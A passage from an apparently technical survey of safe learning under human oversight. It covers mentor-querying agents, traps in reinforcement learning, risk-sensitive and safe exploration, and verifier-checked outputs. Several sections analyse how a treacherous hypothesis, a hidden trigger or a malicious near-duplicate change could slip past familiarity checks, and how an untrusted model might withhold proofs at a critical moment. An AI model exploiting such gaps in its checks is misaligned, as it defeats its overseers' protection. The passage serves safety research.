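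3. The agent searches its recorded answers for an input within distance r on which the mentor took the *same* action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor, unless it has just done so, and records the answer.
4. If it hasn't asked by this point, it takes the proposed action.

The search in step 3 depends on the proposed action as well as the input. If Hedge proposes waiting, having seen a similar load before helps only if the engineer waited on that occasion. An action the mentor has never taken has no recorded input, so the agent always asks before taking it for the first time.

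If there are more than two actions, the agent runs a copy of the algorithm for each one, which multiplies the bounds on regret and on the number of questions by the number of actions.

### Why the moment of the error drops out

Whenever the agent takes an action y without asking, it has a recorded input x′ within distance r on which the mentor took y. Local generalization then gives

> μₜ(x, y) = μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′)) ≥ μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − L · r.

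So no error adds more than Lr to the mentor's risk. The same cap applies at every step, not just on average, so it holds even if an adversary chooses when the agent errs. In the running example, if 1,000,000 is the loss from a catastrophe, L is 1 and r is 0.0001, then an error on the critical decision adds at most 100 to the expected loss.

Hedge separately keeps small risks from adding up by limiting the number of mistakes. When the mentor is almost always safe, total regret is roughly the number of mistakes times Lr.

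The two parts can also fail separately. If the mentor's policy isn't in the class, Hedge may make far more mistakes than expected, but the cap on each one still holds. The mentor's answers to the random questions would reveal this by repeatedly differing from Hedge's proposals. If the mentor's standards change over time, old records become misleading and the cap can fail. An operator can check for this by asking the mentor some of the recorded questions again.

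The cap applies to every proposed action, including one from a treacherous hypothesis. When such a hypothesis proposes something harmful, the agent asks for help unless the mentor has taken the same action in a very similar situation. If the mentor has, local generalization implies that the action is almost as safe as the mentor's. The bound on questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, whereas in the previous section each treacherous hypothesis could require a separate question to the mentor.

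In principle, the proposals could come from a trained network that nobody trusts. The cap would still hold as long as the network couldn't influence the records or the measure of distance. The limit on the number of mistakes would no longer hold.

### The cost over a million decisions

A smaller radius r makes each error cheaper but requires more questions. Plaut and colleagues choose r so that, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the dimension of the input space. For a million decisions and L = 1, this gives:

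| Dimension n | Mistakes | Cap on the added risk of each | Total regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 720,000 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 966,000 |

In one dimension, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 99% of the mentor's, and the mentor makes a tenth of the decisions. In ten dimensions, it is about 60% of the mentor's, even though the mentor makes 72% of the decisions. A single error there can add 27 percentage points to the risk, so the cap offers little protection at the critical decision.

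Building up familiar territory takes far more recorded answers in high dimensions. Covering a line of length 1 at a radius of 0.0001 takes roughly 10,000 answers, while covering a ten-dimensional space at the same radius takes roughly 10⁴⁰. By the same formula, reducing regret to 0.01 in ten dimensions would take 10⁴² decisions. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions.

The omitted factors also matter. For a class with Littlestone dimension 1, including the logarithm raises the regret in the first row from 0.01 to about 0.15, which lowers the agent's chance to 86% of the mentor's. Computation is another obstacle, because with a VC dimension of 10 and the settings in the first row, Hedge may have to track about 10⁵⁶ policies. Plaut and colleagues are optimistic that known techniques could make the algorithm more efficient.

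For inputs on a line, they also give a simpler algorithm with small constants that works when an adversary chooses every input. Over a million decisions, it could divide a line of length 1 into 20,000 intervals, ask for help once in each, and reuse the answer there. After 50 inputs in an interval, it splits the interval in half and asks again in any half that has no answer yet.

If the mentor's policy is a single cutoff and L is 1, errors occur only in the interval that contains the cutoff. The first 50 errors each add at most 1/20,000 to the risk, the next 50 each add at most half as much, and so on, for a total of at most 0.005. The agent asks at most 40,000 questions, because a million inputs allow at most 20,000 splits and each split leaves at most one half without an answer. An adversary can still force errors around the cutoff forever, but later ones add less and less to the risk.

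### A catastrophe confined to a tiny region

Local generalization fails, or holds only with an enormous L, when a tiny change in the input can make a safe action dangerous. Suppose the mentor waits on every input between 0 and 1 except in a range one millionth wide, where waiting is certain to cause a catastrophe. The middle of that range is half a millionth from an input on which the mentor waits, so L must be at least two million. With r = 0.0001, the cap on added risk is then at least 200, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

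The theorem would require a radius of at most a quarter of a millionth in this case. Covering the line at that radius could take millions of recorded answers, more than the number of decisions, so the agent would almost always ask for help.

Plaut and colleagues prove that some assumption must rule out cases like this. They again divide the line into sections, but now the mentor takes a special action in only one, chosen at random. Any departure from the mentor's action causes a catastrophe. The inputs are uniformly random and the class of policies is very simple, so local generalization is the only assumption that fails.

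With 100,000 sections and 10,000 questions, the agent has at most a 10% chance of ever asking in the special section. About ten of a million inputs fall there, so the agent has about a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. As the number of steps T grows, that probability approaches 1 for any agent whose rate of asking goes to zero.

A hidden trigger can get past the familiarity check if it makes a familiar action disastrous. For example, engineers may approve hundreds of software changes a day, and a malicious change may differ from a harmless one by a single line. The agent has many records of approvals for changes that look almost the same, so the approval passes the check. A trigger that makes a model propose something the mentor has never done is much less dangerous, because the agent would ask for help.

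The random questions give some warning if L, the assumed cap on harm, is too low. Whenever the mentor's answer differs from what the agent would have done, a person can estimate the harm the agent's action would have caused and compare it with L. But 100,000 random questions have only about a 10% chance of reaching a region that contains one millionth of the inputs.

Plaut raises a related difficulty with close calls. A car that misses another by inches is in almost the same situation as one that hits it, but the outcomes are very different. This difference is hard to capture with any assumption that risk varies smoothly.

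### What a network's sense of similarity would have to satisfy

Whether local generalization holds depends on how situations are encoded as numbers. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, an encoding that treats size as an ordinary number violates the assumption, while one that places the two spots far apart could satisfy it. The agent only needs to know the distance to the nearest recorded input with a given action, not the encoding or L.

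In a practical system, a trained neural network would probably supply that distance. Rearranging the assumption shows what the network would have to guarantee for every pair of inputs:

> distance(x, x′) ≥ (change in risk from using the answer for x′ on x) / L.

If L is 1 and using one input's answer for another would turn a safe decision into a certain catastrophe, the two inputs must be at least 1 apart. That distance is 10,000 times the radius in the first row of the table. This must also hold for inputs that an attacker designs to look familiar.

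If the network's distances are too large, the agent asks for help more often, but the cap on each error still holds. Distances that are too small are dangerous because they raise the cap. If they are a tenth of the proper distance, the cap is ten times as high.

A network could satisfy the inequality trivially by treating every input as far from every other, but the agent would then have to ask for help every time. To be useful, the network must also place inputs close together when their differences don't affect safety. This requires information about which differences matter, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn from the mentor. Ordinary training may not provide that information, because it does little to make a network separate inputs by a feature that has never affected the right answer.

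The proof assumes exact distances, which Plaut calls unrealistic. Many methods exist for detecting inputs unlike the training data, but it is an open question whether any of them measures a distance with the required property.

### Experiments on asking for help

Evidence on this question comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so nothing shows whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand wall. The agent learns to collect the coin about 95% of the time, but when researchers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the wall.

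*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested an agent that asks an expert what to do when it is less confident in its next action than it usually was in training. The agent always did better asking this way than never asking, even when it asked very rarely. But it tended to ask repeatedly only after it had made a mistake, which would be too late if the decision were critical.

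Plaut describes a follow-up, led by Pavel Czempin, in which the expert takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over randomly chosen levels. One compares several networks, and the other measures how far an input is from familiar data, which is close to what the theorem requires. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect. Two screens that differ in this way can look almost the same but require different actions.

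Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asks for help when its confidence in its preferred action is low. In the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step, so it is likely to get help if it spends a long time on a level. Plaut points out that the second method works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wrong goal were fatal, help would often come too late. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader benchmark for methods that learn when to hand over to an expert.

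Language models have some useful ability to recognize risk. In a 2025 experiment led by Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, 12 models attempted 144 simulated tasks using tools such as web browsers. Telling the models to quit in specified situations, such as when they couldn't rule out negative consequences, raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just telling them they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

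The experiment didn't test a prompt that encouraged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not explain the whole improvement. The scores are also averages, so they don't show whether the models quit when an error would have done the most harm.

Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, study a setting closer to the theory. Their agent classifies embeddings, lists of numbers that represent text. For each one, it either calls a costly expert or guesses without learning whether it was right. But the embeddings come at random from a fixed distribution, so no adversary chooses when each one appears.

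All these methods need an expert who can respond in time. Liaw and Plaut (2026) considered an agent that has no expert to ask but has a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The agent sees the result of its trained policy only when it uses that policy. It tries the policy in situations within a certain distance of familiar ones and uses the fallback everywhere else. If rewards can't fall faster than L per unit of distance, an error at distance R from a familiar situation reduces the reward by at most about LR.

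The agent increases the exploration distance for longer runs, which also raises the cap on each error. The theorem guarantees sublinear regret, not subconstant, and requires situations to arrive at random. It therefore gives much weaker protection against an error at the worst moment than a guarantee with a mentor does.

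## Reinforcement learning when some actions cannot be undone

The guarantee in the previous section doesn't penalize an action for leading to worse inputs later. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to earn rewards while its actions change its situation, and one action can leave it with poor rewards from then on. The usual model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action. These alone determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state.

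A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never recover the value it has lost. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example. An agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that a and b swap roles. The agent can't tell the two apart before it acts. Any learner has at least a 50% chance of falling into the trap on its first action in one of the two environments, by the coin-flip argument from the section on mistake bounds. In that environment, it loses at least about 500,000 on average over a million steps.

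The first decision here is critical only because, in this environment, it fixes the reward of every later one. An operator who looks at the reward for each step separately may not notice this. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent takes a serious risk whether it tries the action or ignores it.

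### How the usual regret bounds avoid traps

Many regret bounds assume that the process resets after each episode, as a video game does, so a trap ruins only one episode. Others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) objects that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly.

A less obvious approach is to redefine regret so that it compares the agent at each step with the best policy from its current state. Suppose an agent takes b at the first step of Kosoy's first environment. It receives almost no reward in a million steps, but the best policy would receive none from inside the trap either, so regret stops growing once the agent is trapped. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for this kind of regret eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random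 exploration.

Readers can check whether a regret bound rules out falling into a trap by calculating the regret of an agent that falls into one at the first step. If that regret is small enough to satisfy the bound, the bound does not rule it out.

### What a limit on expected cost allows

Much work on safe reinforcement learning uses *constrained* MDPs, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition. A policy is feasible if its expected total cost over a run is at most a limit κ, and the learner looks for the feasible policy with the highest expected reward.

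Suppose a controller runs a power grid for 100 days. Each day it can run the lines cautiously or near capacity, and running them near capacity saves 1. This is harmless unless a line fails on the last day, when demand peaks. That happens in 1% of runs, and the grid then collapses permanently at a cost of 1,000. The limit κ is 10.

Running near capacity every day saves 100 and has an expected cost of 1% × 1,000 = 10, which is exactly the limit. Being cautious on the last day saves 99 and has no expected cost, because collapse is possible only on that day, when demand peaks. A learner that solves the constrained problem perfectly therefore picks the first policy, accepting a 1% risk of collapse to save 1 more. If an attacker can cut a line that day, the collapse is certain and the cost is 100 times the limit.

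*SteinGate* (2026) makes the general criticism that a policy can meet an expected-cost limit by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes this kind of limit from the stronger requirement that every step be safe, and from a limit δ on the probability of ever leaving the safe states.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to choose costs that limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state. For a run of n states, let each unsafe state cost 1 − δ/n and each safe state cost −δ/n. The total cost is then the number of unsafe states minus δ. If the average total cost across runs is at most 0, the average number of unsafe states per run is at most δ, and so is the probability of reaching any. With δ at 0.1%, this limit rules out running near capacity every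 day.

The probability still depends on how often lines fail by chance, which an attacker can change. It also describes the finished policy, but the agent may do damage while learning. Plaut and colleagues observe that guarantees for the learning period usually assume the agent either knows exactly which actions are unsafe, or knows a fully safe policy and gets periodic resets.

An operator can check a finished policy by counting collapses, but as with the tests in an earlier section, this takes hundreds of runs.

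### Learning to protect the worst episodes

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) applies CVaR, the average over the worst fraction τ of cases, to an episode's total reward. If savings and costs both count toward the reward in the grid example, running near capacity every day averages 100 − 1,000 = −900 over the worst 1% of runs. Being cautious on the last day gives 99 in every run, so it has the higher CVaR. With τ = 1%, CVaR also accounts for an attacker who makes line failures up to 100 times as common.

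To maximize CVaR, the agent must track the reward it has already earned. It starts each episode with a budget b and subtracts each reward it receives. For a given b, it minimizes the expected amount by which its total reward falls below b.

This can leave the agent with no reason to avoid traps late in an episode. Rewards in this model are never negative, so once the agent has earned b, no later action can create a shortfall. A designer could fix this by giving most of the reward at the end of the episode.

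The guarantee limits regret over K episodes that all start from the same state. With S states, A actions and a tail fraction of τ, Wang and colleagues prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to √(SAK/τ) in the worst case. A tail fraction ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many episodes for the same regret per episode. The proof uses actions that fail with probability τ and actions that fail slightly less often, which a learner can tell apart only by trying them and counting the failures. If τ is 1%, 10,000 trials include about 100 failures, each of which requires a new grid.

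Their algorithm matched this rate only if total rewards varied continuously. That excludes the most relevant case, since a grid either collapses or doesn't. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removed the condition without changing the algorithm. The algorithm picks the budget b that maximizes b − V/τ, where V is its optimistic estimate of the expected shortfall. This expression is zero when the budget is zero, so it is at least zero for the chosen budget. V is therefore at most τb, which is at most τ, and the true expected shortfall is at most τ plus the estimation error. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no larger than its mean, and this bound on the variance gives the better rate.

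The rate applies only when the number of episodes is very large. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and τ = 1%, Chen's condition requires about 40 billion episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

An agent that cannot be reset can explore outward from states it knows to be safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* defines safety as being able to return. Finding the best exploration policy under this restriction is NP-hard in general, so the method searches a smaller set of guaranteed-safe policies. In simulations that included exploring Martian terrain, the method explored better than classical methods.

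*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends this to cases where the agent has to learn which states are safe. Suppose a rover can handle slopes of up to 25 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 1 degree per meter. If the rover measures a slope of 20 degrees, it can handle the slope anywhere within 5 meters. It also checks that it can reach a point and get back, so it stays out of a flat crater it couldn't climb out of. It then visits points near the edge of the area it has found to be safe, where new readings could extend that area.

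When the results of actions are partly random, the agent may have no path that is certain to lead back to safety. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) accepts a state if the agent always has some chance of returning to the safe set and can't leave the states it considers immediately safe while it tries. The expected time to return is then finite.

These methods aim to keep every step safe with high probability, so an adversary gains little by choosing when errors occur. They need a safe starting point, a correct limit on how fast safety can change, and a model of where each action leads. For a rover, a narrow crevasse between two readings would violate that limit. Readings outside the predicted range give some warning if they come before the rover reaches the crevasse. The agent may also never reach a better region beyond unsafe ground.

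### Delegating when a surviving hypothesis forbids the action

Kosoy replaces the safe starting point with a mentor, whom she calls an advisor. The agent can delegate any decision to the mentor and then sees the mentor's action and its result. A mentor is *sane* if it never enters a trap and, in every state, has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

A sane mentor need not be skilled, and it can choose almost at random when every action is safe. An agent that always delegates may therefore earn far less reward than it could, so it has to learn to do better than its mentor.

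It starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each combines a model of the environment with a model of the mentor, and the mentor is sane under all of them. The agent then repeats the following steps:

1. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks all the surviving hypotheses. If any of them gives the mentor zero probability of taking that action in the current state, the agent delegates.
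3. It updates its beliefs using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's action.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions that all the remaining hypotheses allow until the next draw. If there are no such actions, it delegates.

As long as the true hypothesis has not been ruled out, the second step allows only actions that the real mentor might take. A sane mentor never enters a trap, so none of these actions leads into one, and the agent doesn't need to be told what a trap looks like. In the two-environment example, the hypotheses are that the mentor always takes a and that the mentor always takes b. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates, sees the mentor take a, and then knows which environment it is in.

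The fourth step makes the agent take a calculated risk, because otherwise even a very unlikely hypothesis could force it to delegate. The agent can discard hypotheses at most N − 1 times before the true one is gone, and each time the probability of discarding the true one is at most η. The added risk over the whole run is therefore at most η(N − 1), regardless of when an adversary would want an error to occur.

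With 100 hypotheses and η at one in 10,000, the bound is about 1%. This is an average over equally likely hypotheses. For a single unfavorable hypothesis, the bound is 100 times as high, or 99%, and an adversary who can choose the environment could make that hypothesis the true one.

Halving η halves the risk but doubles the number of times the agent delegates. Each delegation provides at least about ηε of information on average, and the agent needs ln N in total to identify the true hypothesis, so it delegates about ln N/(ηε) times. With the same 100 hypotheses and ε at 10%, that is about 460,000 delegations, ignoring a constant factor.

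If the agent plans over a horizon of h steps, the best balance makes regret grow as h^(3/4) and the number of delegations as h^(1/4). For a million steps, those rates give about 32,000 and 32, but these figures leave out large factors. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε at 10%, the proven bound on regret falls below a tenth of the total reward only for horizons above about 280 billion steps, even if the unspecified constant is 1.

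The η that is best for regret also allows a high risk of traps. Calculated from the rate alone, η is about 3% for a million steps, and with ten hypotheses the bound on the risk of discarding the true one is about 28%. A much smaller η is better when traps are the main concern, although it requires more questions.

If every hypothesis reaches zero probability, either the true hypothesis was not in the original set or the agent has discarded it. Kosoy allows the algorithm to do anything at that point, because the proof already counts this case as a failure. In a real system, it would be safer to hand control to the mentor permanently.

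### Assuming the worst among plausible worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can consider infinitely many world-models, including ones in which the next observation depends on the entire history. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models, and it follows the policy for which this is highest.

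A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so it also learns from a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. If the modeled mentor would do better in the sampled world than the agent's worst case, by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

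The safety proof uses an imaginary copy of the true world. Let E be some event that has never happened, such as a total blackout. The copy behaves exactly like the true world until E happens, after which every reward is zero. The evidence can't distinguish the two before E happens, so the copy's weight stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough to keep the copy in the set, the agent expects nothing from any policy that would now cause E. It picks another policy or lets the mentor choose. The result is

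> Pr[the agent is ever the first to cause E] ≤ (1 − β)/(c · w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world. Like the limit for the imitator in an earlier section, this covers the whole run, so choosing the moment doesn't help an adversary. It applies to every event that is simple enough for the list to contain such a copy, even if the designers never thought of it.

The safety result requires extreme pessimism. If w and c are both one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires 1 − β to be 10⁻¹⁴. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which always assuming the worst did more harm than good. Their agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking goes to zero, but they don't bound how long this takes. The performance result compares the agent with the mentor from whatever situation the agent has reached, so only the safety result protects against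 traps.

The mentor can still complete a harmful event that the agent has brought close. In one of their examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns more. The agent learns to prefer heads, so an observer eventually becomes 99% certain that the choices aren't from a fair coin. The theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost never takes the final step that convinces the observer, so the mentor almost always takes it, by chance. The mentor could also complete a harm that builds up gradually, if the mentor doesn't notice how close it is.

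### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Kosoy's agent works with a finite number of states, and Cohen and Hutter's has no regret bound for a finite run. Plaut and colleagues give what may be the first sublinear regret bound for an agent in an infinite state space with traps and no resets. They derive it in three steps, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

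The first step starts with a learner that sees the right answer after every decision. The modified learner asks the mentor about an average of k of the T decisions, chosen at random, and learns only from those answers. This multiplies the bound on mistakes by T/k, as with the sampled reviews in an earlier section.

The second step adds the familiarity check from the previous section. Assuming local generalization, this check limits the harm from each remaining mistake. Multiplying that limit by the number of mistakes gives R, a bound on the total risk the agent adds to the mentor's.

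The third step keeps the same algorithm but runs the mentor separately from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided loses reward at every later time step. Plaut and colleagues divide this loss into the part caused by taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and the part caused by being in worse states.

To limit the second part, they assume local generalization for the transitions, so that borrowing an answer from a similar state barely changes the probabilities of the next state. The agent's probability of being in any set of states then stays within R of the mentor's at every step. Since the agent can lose at most 1 per step, total regret is at most (T + 1)R.

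For a million decisions, with local generalization constant L = 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms, the result depends on the number of dimensions that describe a state:

| Dimensions | Regret as a share of the maximum reward | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 32,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 53% | 530,000 |
| 100 | 93% | 930,000 |

In ten dimensions, reducing the share to 1% would take 10⁴⁴ decisions. Even in one dimension, including the logarithm for the simplest policy classes raises the share from 3% to about 44%.

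A bound on total regret also does not rule out failures late in the run. With a total regret of 32,000, the agent could fall into a trap in every run, as long as it did so in the last 32,000 steps. The bound R applies at each step, so it is more useful to someone worried about a critical decision. In the first row, R is about 3%, so when the critical decision arrives, the chance that the grid has already collapsed is at most about 3 percentage points higher than it would be under the mentor.

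Plaut and colleagues compare their result with Kosoy's. Her agent has to calculate the probability of every hypothesis, which is practical only if there are few of them. Theirs needs no list of possible environments, but it does need to measure the distance between states. With finitely many states, Kosoy's agent doesn't need that measurement, and its guarantee avoids the sharp weakening that comes with extra dimensions. Her agent can also become better than its mentor, while theirs never observes a reward and is guaranteed only to do almost as well as its mentor. Which approach is better depends on whether the designer trusts a short list of hypotheses more than a measure of similarity.

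### When the true environment is not on the list

Another approach is to have a person watch the agent and step in when something looks dangerous. Cohen and Hutter, who cite work by Saunders and colleagues as an example, point out that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. The agent then needs some caution of its own, which raises the question of what happens when its beliefs are badly wrong.

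Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested this with a choice between two slot-machine arms. One paid 1 with probability 70% and the other with probability 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. They compared an ordinary Bayesian agent with an *infra-Bayesian* one, which can consider several possibilities without assigning them probabilities and judges each action by its worst expected result among them. In this test, those possibilities were safe and risky worlds.

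When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agent initially believed that only 1% were, it suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent suffered one in 4% of runs, the same as a Bayesian agent with the correct belief.

The reported regrets imply that each run had 100 steps and that each pull of the risky arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. An agent that pulled that arm until its first catastrophe would suffer one in 63% of runs, close to the observed 65%, so the misinformed agent apparently learned about the danger mainly by experiencing it. It could still use what it learned because the catastrophe was a large loss and the run continued, whereas after a real trap it would be too late.

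Caution led to high regret in safe worlds. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, while the Bayesian agent had them in 1.5% of runs. But the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about 100 times the Bayesian agent's 0.4 and almost the highest possible in a safe world, because it nearly always chose the worse arm. The agent already considered risky worlds possible, so the experiment shows robustness to a wrong probability but doesn't test a danger the agent never considered. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear, so the loss per step need not shrink.

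UK AISI asks for an algorithm with sublinear regret when the environment contains traps and may lie outside the hypothesis class. It knows of no earlier work that provides one. It suggests password-guessing games as the standard test. In a simple version, one password opens a vault and any wrong guess locks it forever. Suppose that under every hypothesis on Kosoy's list, the same wrong password opens the vault and the mentor would use it. The agent then enters that password without asking and locks the vault. No hypothesis loses any probability beforehand, so the operator gets no warning.

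Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need a list of environments, but its limit on mistakes assumes that the mentor's policy is in a known class. Suppose the best policy in the class differs from the mentor's on 1% of a million decisions. With one dimension, L = 1 and the radius of 0.001 that their formula gives, each of those 10,000 mistakes can add 0.001 to the risk. The bound is then 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the total to 1% would require a radius of one millionth, and covering a line of length 1 that finely could take a million answers from the mentor, one for every decision in the run.

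## Checking every output before it takes effect

The guarantees in the last few sections depend on how the learner works, including which hypotheses it considers and when it asks for help. Another approach does not restrict how the learner works. A checker examines each answer, and nobody acts on the answer until the checker accepts it.

An average error bound can fail on a case that someone chooses. A checker can have a stronger property called *soundness*:

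> For every case x and every wrong answer y, Pr[the checker accepts y] ≤ s.

The number s is the *soundness error*. This probability doesn't depend on where x comes from, because the only randomness is in the coins the checker flips after the answer arrives. An adversary can choose the moment, the case and the wrong answer, but can't choose how those coins land.

### Checking a matrix product

Suppose an untrusted system multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and returns C. Freivalds' algorithm checks the result without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random vector r, whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr, which is always true if C is correct.

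For example, if the correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and the system returns 51 instead of 50, the test catches the error whenever the second entry of r is 1. In general, a wrong C has a wrong entry in some column j. Whatever the other entries of r are, the test misses the error for at most one of the two values of the jth entry. Each trial therefore misses a wrong answer with probability at most ½, and 20 independent trials all miss it with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

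If the critical decision in the running example depends on this product, the expected loss from a wrong answer is at most about 1. An average error rate of one in a million would still allow the full loss of 1,000,000.

The check also takes little computation. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product in the ordinary way takes a billion.

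The guarantee requires coin flips that the system can't predict. If the second entry of r is predictably 0, the system can put any error in the second column and still pass the check. An operator can look for this by rechecking old answers with coin flips from another source, since a wrong answer that passed only because the flips were predictable will almost certainly fail the new check.

### Models that prove their own answers

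Few tasks have such a simple check. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to supply evidence that makes its answers easy to check. They use *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier questions a prover and then accepts or rejects its claim. The verifier is a program that people write by hand, and it must meet two conditions:

- *Completeness*: some honest prover can convince it of the correct answer on every case.
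- *Soundness*: on every case, no prover can convince it of a wrong answer with probability above s, even with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code.

The model's own guarantee holds only on average. A model is *β-self-proving* if it convinces the verifier with probability at least β on a random case from a stated distribution. It must then be correct with probability at least β − s on such a case.

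If training goes badly or the cases change, β falls and the verifier rejects more answers. Soundness is unaffected because it holds for every possible prover. It therefore holds even when the trained network chooses when to err, a case that mistake bounds leave out. Such a network can still withhold a valid proof at the critical decision, and the loss then depends on the fallback, as with abstention.

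Amit and colleagues tested this on a small language model that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53 and the proof is the pair 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this equation and that 53 divides both numbers. These two checks are enough because any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so none can be larger. The verifier uses no randomness, and its soundness error is zero.

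| What the model learned from | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The last model gives wrong answers seven times as often as the first. The verifier rejects all of these, but it also rejects correct answers that the model failed to prove. It rejects 4% of cases overall, so a million decisions would include 40,000 rejections, about 26,000 of them for correct answers.

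Learning from example proofs provably succeeds under idealized conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. If those conditions fail, the verifier may reject more answers, but it won't accept more wrong ones.

Rewarding a model when a verifier program accepts its answer has since become a common way to train large language models. A developer who then releases the model without the verifier keeps the average guarantee but loses the one that holds for every case.

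Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, tested general-purpose AI agents as provers on 100 cases. In one type of problem, the agent must show that two networks of points and lines have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the agent which one it picked. If the structures are the same, the agent can only guess, so it has a 2⁻²³ chance of answering 23 such questions correctly.

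GPT-5.6 Sol, no longer OpenAI's newest model, passed an average of 62 cases. In eight of the 40 cases with several rounds of questions, it found the right method but failed to complete the proof. The pass rate probably understates what such agents can do on ordinary tasks, because the researchers kept only cases that at least one weaker model had failed. But it suggests that a system relying on such proofs would often need its fallback.

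### Bounding the probability of harm for each action

A verifier can confirm that a controller calculated the flows in a power grid correctly, but not that the grid will keep working after the controller's next action, because that depends on the world as well as on the output. Bengio and colleagues address this by calculating an upper limit on the probability of harm for each proposed action.

Their system starts with a list of theories about the world, each of which predicts both the data and the probability of harm. It updates their weights as data arrive and keeps a top set, using the same rule and the same parameter α as the imitator in an earlier section. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every possible action,

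> true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory in the top set.

This holds as long as the true theory stays in the top set, which the earlier result makes probable. A *guardrail* then rejects any action whose limit exceeds a threshold C.

The bound assumes that the true theory is on the list, that the designer can set α without overestimating w, and that the system calculates the weights exactly. It also needs data that show what counts as harm.

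Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler version for independent data from a fixed distribution. It uses only the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. It holds only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't give that number, so an operator can't tell when the protection begins.

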